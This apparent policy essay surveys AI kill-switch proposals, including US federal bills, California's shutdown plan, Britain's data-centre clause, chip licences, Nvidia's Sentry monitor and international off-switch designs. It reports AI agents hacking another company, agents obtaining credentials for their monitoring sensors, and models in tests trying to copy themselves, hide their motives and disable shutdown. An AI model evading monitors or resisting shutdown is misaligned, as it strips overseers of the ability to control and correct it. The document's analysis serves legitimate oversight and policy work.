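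Kennedy's approach would prevent a Secretary from shutting down a company for political reasons and let the people closest to the system act first. But OpenAI could already stop its agents on 27 June, when staff investigated an accurate alert and let the test continue. Anthropic disabled two models in one evening. Companies that run their own models can usually stop them, so a law requiring a switch would change little unless it also dealt with when they must use it.

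### Arguments over the AI Kill Switch Act

Supporters such as Steinhauser argue that no law requires the companies building the most powerful models to be able to shut them down when something goes wrong. Lieu adds that the government needs a clear authority and process, because in June it had to "awkwardly use an export law", as his office put it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks a reliable means of control would help the industry, because customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can stop them.

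The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll measured support for requiring a switch, which both bills do, so it is not evidence that voters want the Homeland Security Secretary to control the switch.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers the debate misplaced. He told NBC News that AI systems are not yet taking over computers on their own and becoming impossible to switch off. Giella reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July breach largely supports his view, but monitoring alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had dismissed an accurate alert.

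Semafor raises the opposite worry, that a switch may be hard to build because models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, says some of this happened in controlled tests. Attempts to evade shutdown in a test don't prove that a model could get past a company's real defences. Still, the possibility that one could is a reason to require proof that a switch works, which the bill does not do.

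Another objection is that the Trump administration would decide when to order a shutdown, which The Next Web called "the catch". The order would come from the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, who serves under the president. The administration's Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic when the Commerce Department sent its letter in June. The bill's fixed list of incidents, audit and court review would make a politically motivated order harder to defend than the June one. But the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, and a company could be offline for weeks before a court overruled him.

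The Logic reports another argument from Silicon Valley, that slowing American AI would help Chinese developers, who would not stop. This argument is stronger against a long pause for the whole industry than against an order to one company after an incident. It would become stronger against such an order if the order lasted a long time, which could happen because it has no expiry date.

### Trump's position

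President Trump has opposed new AI regulation in general. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Trump replied on Truth Social two days later, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

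The administration's own conduct is harder to reconcile with that view. In June it ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners. After OpenAI disclosed the July breach, Reuters reported that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. The Logic noted that the administration had been playing down talk abroad that it held an AI kill switch. Signing the AI Kill Switch Act would make that position difficult to maintain, because the law would give the administration such a switch.

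Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because it is voluntary, it gives no official the power to order a shutdown. Several of the same companies had already agreed to show the authorities new models before release, but DW notes that this commitment was also voluntary and did not require a kill switch.

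### The bills after the midterm elections

Neither bill was likely to pass before the November elections. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day before Kennedy's attempt that senators expected none of the AI bills to advance. Kennedy saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI. The House was about to recess until after the elections, and its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said Congress should not rush AI legislation.

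The Democrats then won control of both chambers. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth most senior post, which he takes up in January 2027. He wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then, in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress, but on 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Either his bill or Kennedy's will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January, and its sponsor will have to introduce it again.

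Trump could still veto a bill passed by a friendlier Congress. He said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the Democrats would almost certainly need many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

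Supporters of federal AI legislation also disagree about whether it should replace state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not yet released a revised bill. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject any bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. His own bill would override state law only on the disclosure of records that companies submit, so states could still create their own shutdown powers.

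## Reserve powers proposed in California and Britain

In November 2026, an expert panel recommended that California be able to order the company that controls a dangerous AI model to switch it off. In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament have proposed letting a minister shut down entire data centres, and that order could go to the operator of the data centre where a model runs. Both governments would use these powers only in extreme cases. Neither power was law at the end of November 2026.

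### From a veto to an executive order

California's legislature passed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the digest in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million or used a great deal of computing power, and it let the developer decide when to shut one down.

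Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to legislators, quoted in PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also feared that the bill would hold back innovation. Several of the largest developers had opposed it, while more than 100 employees of AI companies had urged him to sign.

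Newsom was right that the bill's requirement would not have covered small, dangerous models, but that is a poor reason to do without a switch. A tested way to stop the largest models would still have made them safer.

The following year Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most serious safety incidents. These involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A company might therefore not have to report that its agents had broken into another company's computers if nobody was hurt.

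The hacking incidents of summer 2026 changed Newsom's position. On 18 September he signed an executive order giving two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California could require a kill switch. The order did not impose one, as The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) notes. It also asked the agencies to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies and requiring the companies to report whenever they lose control of a system. Newsom said he was acting because President Trump was doing nothing. He is widely expected to run for president in 2028, so he had a political motive to draw that contrast.

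### California's plan: the developer acts first

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. The four-member panel included Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI regulation. The governor's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes the power broadly, as "authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency". According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply only when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong.

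Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, describes the proposed procedure in more detail:

1. The developer has the main responsibility for containing a fault as soon as it finds one.
2. It must report a serious safety incident within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. The current limit is 15 days.
3. The state can order a shutdown if the danger is grave, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer cannot or will not act.
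4. The order stays in force while a court considers any appeal.

Letting the developer act first makes sense because its engineers know the system and can choose the narrowest stop that will work. But legislators would have to decide how long the state must wait before concluding that a developer has failed. They would also need to provide for quick appeals, since a company that was right to object would be offline until the court ruled.

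Like the federal bill, the plan would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but the new reporting rules might have helped earlier. If they covered alerts like the one on 27 June, the state would have heard about the agents' behaviour almost two weeks before the breach. That would have helped only if state officials took the alert more seriously than OpenAI's staff did.

Each developer would have to prepare a shutdown procedure with the cloud companies whose computers it uses. The procedure would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access to the model. Requests like the one Anthropic sent Amazon in June would then be routine. If a developer refused an order, the state could in principle turn to the cloud company instead.

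Independent bodies would test these procedures regularly. According to Al Bayan, they would check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The testers would need to be independent in practice. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. The panel therefore recommends that California should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, CalMatters reports.

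The panel accepts that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable, and says a complete shutdown should be a last resort. Testing whether a model can copy itself matters because preventing an escape is much easier than finding and stopping every copy afterwards.

The new plan would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut those systems down. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to this plan, because smaller models could still fall outside it. However, there is now more evidence than in 2024 that large models can cause trouble, and Newsom had said regulation should be based on such evidence.

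The panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. A cap could take effect before anything had gone wrong, so it would need a different trigger from an emergency shutdown.

No bill could follow immediately, because legislators were away from Sacramento until 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law. For now, the state has to rely on the courts. In the week the recommendations came out, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

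### Britain's plan: shut down the data centre

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. In spring 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. ControlAI, a campaign group, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. Eleven other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored it, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

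The House of Commons debated the Bill on 16 June without adding Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, with support from Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Its text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The clause would not create the power directly but would allow the government to do so through regulations. A Secretary of State could then order a shutdown on reasonable grounds to believe that three things were true:

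- There is a security or operational compromise in a network or information system that the Bill covers.
- An AI system has caused or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

The AI system does not have to be acting on its own, so the clause would also cover a criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid. But the minister could not act just because testers found a model dangerous, since the first condition requires an actual compromise.

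Sobel's version covered only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which might have excluded a model still in testing. Clement-Jones's version includes any AI system "operating from data centres", so it could apply to a test like OpenAI's, provided that the test ran in a British data centre and threatened systems the Bill protects.

Data centre operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, set up a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Anyone who failed to meet these requirements could face up to two years in prison.

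The offence concerns preparation, though, and the clause does not expressly make it a crime to ignore a shutdown order. Ministers would gain powers to close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence or was about to commit it. An operator that had prepared well but refused an order might therefore escape both the penalty and the forced shutdown, unless the regulations also required operators to obey such orders.

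If officials closed premises or turned off systems by force, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel those measures and order compensation. This right does not cover the original order, but an operator could presumably still challenge that through judicial review, the ordinary way to contest a minister's decision in court. In the Lords version, a numbering error attaches the right to apply to the High Court to the subsection on criminal penalties. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

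### The government's answer

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government was considering further targeted measures but said they would have to be proportionate. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones argued that ministers lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown and called the proposal a "vital safety net".

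The government is right that Britain cannot stop a model running in another country. An order to a British data centre would not have stopped an attack launched from American computers. But the power could still be useful if an AI system in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals, because shutting it down there could stop the attack even if other copies of the model were running abroad.

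On 19 October the government proposed an AI clause of its own. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the AI clause that the Lords added to the Bill as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. The shutdown power appears to have been dropped. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the Bill.

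Gathering information could help officials understand an attack and prevent the next one, but it would not stop an attack in progress. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, complains that firms would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. One of his company's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and its defences blocked the attempt. Because no incident followed, the company would not have had to tell anyone. OpenAI's alert on 27 June was a similar warning. The government said in October it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

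### The company or the building

| | California's recommendation | The British clause, Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A developer's model, including its training and agents | A data centre, or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale |
| Trigger | Grave danger, and a developer that cannot or will not act | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
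| Speed | The developer gets the first chance to act, then the state can order an immediate shutdown | The minister can act without waiting for the company |
| Review | A court can hear an appeal, but the order stands meanwhile | A report to Parliament within seven days, and a High Court challenge to forced measures |
| Bystanders | People who use the model, wherever they are | Potentially everyone whose services run in the building |

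Shutting down a data centre could do far more damage than shutting down a model. Sobel told the Commons that almost all digital activity relies on data centres, and quoted the government's view that they "underpin almost all economic activity". In the same debate (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah said that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market. A building that hosts a dangerous agent might also hold hospital records, payroll systems and shops' websites. Some of these would move to another site automatically, but others would stop working.

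The Bill may even favour shutting down the data centres whose closure would cause the most disruption. It selects data centres for regulation mainly by capacity, which the minister Kanishka Narayan described in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) as a proxy for how essential they are. A large data centre matters to more people, but it is not necessarily more likely to house a dangerous AI system. The rule on restarting could prolong the disruption, since the operator would have to deal with the AI incident before reopening a building that other customers also depend on.

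A minister could avoid much of this damage by ordering the shutdown of the AI system alone. The clause allows this but does not require the minister to try it first. A better version would permit closing a building only if the operator could not isolate the dangerous system in time. It could also let unaffected customers return before the investigation was complete.

The main advantage of a power over data centres is that it does not depend on the developer. If someone ran stolen or published weights in a British data centre, the operator could cut the electricity. The British approach could therefore stop some of the copies outside the developer's control that California's panel considers hard to disable.

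But officials would first have to find the right data centre. On 27 November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reported disruption to its online services, which it later traced to a cyberattack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that three days after the department's first report, the government had not publicly identified the attackers or the tools. Without that information, a minister would not know which data centre to shut down, or whether it was in Britain. The attack would probably have failed the clause's test of catastrophic risk anyway, because benefit and pension payments continued as normal.

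California could more easily choose what to shut down if a developer reported its own model, and an order could extend to that developer's computers in other states or countries. But the shutdown could then affect people anywhere. As in June, an order from one American authority might take a model away from British hospitals that had no say in the decision.

Clement-Jones also proposed a power closer to California's. Britain's AI Security Institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems and suspend or restrict any that failed to meet them and posed a material risk to essential services. This would target the dangerous system rather than the building, and officials could act before an attack began. It would still be hard to enforce against a foreign company with few staff or computers in Britain.

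### Rehearsing a shutdown

Both plans require practice, but for different parts of a shutdown. British operators would hold exercises to make sure they could receive an order safely and carry it out. California's independent testers would check that the model had stopped and had not copied itself elsewhere. A good drill would do both, because even a perfectly delivered order fails if the agent has already moved to another server.

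While preparing for a test, the US stock exchanges discovered that their plans for reopening the market did not match. In a drill, AI developers and cloud companies could find similar disagreements about who disconnects what, or which keys they have to revoke. They could also measure how long each step takes. Neither proposal sets a maximum time for completing a shutdown, and these measurements would give lawmakers a realistic figure.

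Practising a shutdown with a single model is fairly easy, since a developer can move its users to another model for an hour. Switching off a shared data centre would cut off the customers the drill is meant to protect, so operators would probably test one part of the building at a time or simulate the rest. Hospitals and other essential services would need to take part to show whether their backups worked.

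The secure channel needs testing too. During the Commons debate, one MP said Norway and Denmark had realised that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches that could have disabled their public transport. Attackers could also target equipment that lets a minister shut down a British data centre. Exercises should therefore sometimes include a forged order to test whether the operator refuses it.

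## Chips and licences that can stop the hardware

A minister using the proposed British power would have to know which data centre was running the dangerous system. Some researchers have proposed a switch that could stop AI chips even if nobody knew where they were. Each chip would need a digital licence that expires, and the issuer could stop the chip by not renewing its licence. Axios still described this as a proposal in September 2026. By then Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was launching a different kind of hardware switch, and Congress was considering a law on tracking chips.

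### Why act on chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a chip, unlike a model's weights, is a physical object that a seller can count and refuse to supply, and that very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that train and run large AI models. New competitors can't appear quickly, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rule that bound these three companies would therefore affect most of the industry.

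The rule also might not affect most other computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that only a few countries, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, would have to agree for every cutting-edge AI chip to have such a mechanism. The report's main near-term aim was to enforce export controls. If smugglers took a chip to China, it would stop working when its licence ran out. The issuer has to know who has a chip to catch smugglers, but to stop a dangerous AI system it also has to know what the chip is doing, which is much harder.

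### How a licence would work

CNAS proposed a security module on each chip that would block the chip from operating without an up-to-date licence. Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence is a small file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. His example allows a million billion cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

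The regulator signs each licence with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The process has five steps:

1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the signature is genuine and that it has not used the licence before.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports the problem and refuses to compute.
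4. If it finds one, it records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which the regulator would renew each licence periodically, and an expired licence could slow the chip rather than stop it. That would disrupt a customer less if their renewal was late, but a dangerous agent could keep working on the slowed chip.

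Petrie's 2024 design runs in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the circuits instead. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as addition. Each block would start with no allowance when the chip powered on and would need its own licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

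### A dead man's switch

Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch". Like the pedal on a train, it stops the machine when somebody fails to act. He chose the design because withholding a licence works wherever the chip is, while nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

The chip stops itself, but people decide whether to renew its licence, so the switch is partly autonomous and partly human-operated. It is also slow. If licences last a week, a regulator that decides to stop a chip may have to wait a week, or longer if the chip holds spare licences, which Petrie recommends so that chips do not stop unnecessarily. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be over before the chip stopped.

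Shorter licences would make the switch faster but make faults at the issuer more dangerous. If licences lasted an hour, a two-hour breakdown at the issuer could stop every chip it licensed.

### If the issuer fails

A licence issuer's failure could stop AI services in many countries, even though nothing was wrong with the chips or the models running on them, whereas a train driver who faints stops only one train.

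An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. A broken connection to the issuer is less serious, because if licences last for days, the issuer has time to send new ones by satellite or even on a storage device. Someone who stole the key could instead keep any chip running, and the switch would no longer stop anything. Petrie's remedies include using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent bodies to sign each licence.

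If the licence issuer went bankrupt, healthy chips would also stop, unless another organisation had copies of the keys and the legal right to use them. The danger is greatest if chip makers issue the licences, an option that CNAS leaves open. Petrie would rather have regulators make the decisions, because a manufacturer worried about bad publicity might approve a customer it should refuse. A regulator is less likely to go bankrupt but may be easier for a government to pressure.

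A government could order an issuer on its territory to stop renewing a foreign customer's licences. This would reach further than the June order to Anthropic because it would stop every model on the affected chips, whichever company developed it.

Requiring several signatures could reduce this risk. Petrie suggests that signatures from a fraction of approved regulators, such as two-thirds, might be enough. If any two of three regulators could approve a licence, the chips would keep running when one went out of business or refused under pressure. But a regulator with good reason to stop the chips would have to persuade a second one to refuse. If all three had to sign, each could stop the chips alone. Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto of this kind could "concentrate enormous power" in the hands of each regulator that holds one.

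They also warn that criminals, or even an AI pursuing its own goals, might manipulate a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. They conclude that such mechanisms may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

### Nvidia Sentry

Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Despite its headline, Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* says Sentry is not a universal off switch. It stops individual agents rather than chips, and it doesn't depend on a licence from an outside issuer.

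According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent runs on one processor and Sentry on another, BlueField-4, which sits on the agent's only path to the AI model. Sentry inspects messages between the agent and the model and checks the agent's requests against a set of rules. It also examines the memory the agent is using for signs of an attack or misbehaviour. The company says Sentry can cut the agent off within milliseconds if it breaks a rule.

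Running Sentry on a separate processor should keep it working even if an agent takes over its host machine. This matters because agents obtained credentials for the monitoring sensors in the July incident at OpenAI.

Sentry still has to detect the danger, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says it remains to be seen whether it can do so reliably, since that depends on the rules and on how well the monitoring identifies bad behaviour. If the rules had allowed OpenAI's agents to use the server that carried their messages in June, Sentry would have had to evaluate the content of the messages rather than block the connection.

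The organisation running the agents sets Sentry's rules, so it controls the switch. Nvidia's supporters in the project include Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face, and Anthropic helped with additional security controls. None of this gives a government a way to stop another organisation's agents.

Some cloud services already issue agents with passwords or keys that work only for a limited time, similar to an expiring chip licence. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommended them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Renewing a key late would interrupt only the agents that used it, whereas a fault at a chip-licence issuer could interrupt whole data centres.

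### A US law to track chips

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, targets chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote shutdown function.

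The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, defines the mechanism broadly enough to include periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Officials could learn that a chip had reached China and still have no way to stop it from running. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

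The toughest option is for a chip to emit signals that reveal its location. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

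Nvidia's actions soon supported Foster's account. The company announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had by then cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one in early December 2026.

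A stronger mechanism could combine tracking with a shutdown. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would disable a chip, or limit what it can do, if somebody moved it to an unauthorised area. The proposal is meant to supplement export controls, with no guarantee of perfect security. The firmware would respond only to the chip's location, so it would not stop a dangerous agent running in an approved data centre.

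### Is a disclosed switch a back door?

In 2025, China's cybersecurity agency asked Nvidia whether its chips contained hidden shutdown functions or back doors (secret means of access) that the United States could use, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denied it and argued publicly that chips should have neither kill switches nor back doors.

Nvidia told CNBC that "there is no kill switch" in its location software and that neither the company nor outsiders could use it to disable chips, according to a report reposted by Vietnam Star. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software could use delays in a chip's signals to indicate which country the chip was in. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* says customers could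 choose whether to use it.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this position, because foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can turn off. But the security concern is real, and even researchers who favour controls on chips, such as Sastry and colleagues, accept it.

CNAS replies that governing chips does not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. A disclosed switch, unlike a secret one, lets buyers read the licence terms and arrange a fallback, and lets independent researchers look for flaws. Petrie recommends such independent review because manufacturers may put low costs ahead of security. The maker can publish the design without giving away the signing key, because the chip contains only the public key. The issuer doesn't need access to a customer's data to withhold a licence.

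Disclosing a switch does not change who holds it, though. If Washington controlled the licences, a Chinese company would depend on Washington's approval even if the manual explained exactly how the licences worked. So would a British hospital whose AI software ran on those chips. An attack that disabled the licence issuer would also stop the chips, whether or not the switch had been disclosed.

Buyers would also have to trust that the chip had no second, undisclosed mechanism. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check for unauthorised changes. Chinese buyers would probably trust that audit more if their own inspectors took part.

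The CNAS reply therefore answers the charge of secrecy but not the objection to foreign control. Sharing control of the licences between countries would answer that objection better, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes chips with built-in safeguards for use in international agreements. Sentry avoids that objection because the customer controls it, so Nvidia can sell it without contradicting its argument against kill switches.

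### What chip licences would miss

Millions of chips already in use can run without a licence. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could add a licence requirement to some of them within a year, and that the H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. But Petrie considers firmware less secure than circuits designed for the purpose. Governments could require owners to install the update or make it a condition of buying more chips, though these measures would have the least effect on owners who were already evading the law.

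In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. If they began at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Data centres would then take years to replace their older chips.

The rule would also miss chips from makers that refused to cooperate. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting China's access to AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Chips that Washington could turn off would add to that incentive. Using the switch, or even threatening to, could therefore weaken the concentrated supply that the switch depends on.

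Chip licences would also miss smaller models. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and some models already run on phones and laptops. Extending licences to those devices would affect almost everyone who owns a computer, so Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting consumer hardware.

Even a working licence system cannot distinguish a chip being used to plan a cyberattack from one being used to design a medicine. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, and his design deliberately has only two settings, on and off. Sastry and colleagues say that no mechanism can separate "good AI" from "bad AI", although some could restrict particular kinds of work.

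A regulator would therefore need other evidence, such as a developer's report, to decide which licences to withhold, and a record of who owned each chip. Without both, it might have to stop a whole data centre, as a British minister might, or every chip of a certain type.

Sastry and colleagues describe a more selective option, limiting how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an approved group. This would make it hard to assemble the huge clusters that train frontier models, without affecting smaller jobs. It would do little about a dangerous model that was already trained, because a single copy can run on relatively few chips.

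## Proposals for an international off switch

Chip licences could stop AI chips in any country, but governments would first have to agree on who should issue them. The most ambitious proposals for a master switch start from a similar agreement, under which countries would jointly build the means to halt dangerous AI work by any company or government, anywhere in the world.

In 2023, a group of AI safety researchers called for a symmetric international off-switch, which the United States, Britain, China and other countries would set up together. "Symmetric" presumably means the same rules would bind them all. The switch would rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world if some escaped human control or there was an urgent risk of human extinction. The researchers wanted it ready in advance so that nobody would have to improvise in an emergency. But the proposal was only a paragraph long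 and did not explain who would hold the switch or how it would work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published much more detailed proposals in 2025. Their authors think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, and they want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, which could last decades. They accept that governments do not yet agree, so they mainly ask the world to build the ability to halt.

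### What the switch would consist of

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Most of this permanent institution would operate every day, even if no one ever ordered a halt.

Governments would first have to find the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests using sales records, compulsory reports from owners, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Owners would then have to move their chips into monitored data centres. Under this draft agreement, nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside these centres. Inspectors would have continuing access to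 check what the chips were doing.

Each country would also need a law allowing officials to order a stop, and a chain of command for giving the order. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to use export controls to stop just two models.

Everyone involved would also have to practise using the switch. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* compares it to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour, and proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who does not take part. These drills would show whether the known data centres could stop on command, but not whether a country was hiding another one.

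*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready the parts of an off switch were. "High" meant that no technical obstacle remained, "medium" that significant work remained, and "low" that no working prototype existed.

| Part of the switch | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
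| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Restricting a whole data centre, for example with kill switches for its chips | High |
| Gathering AI chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Chips that securely report their own location | Low |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |

An early version of the switch would therefore depend on inspectors and records rather than on the chips. The grade for location reporting may already be out of date because of Nvidia's new tracking software.

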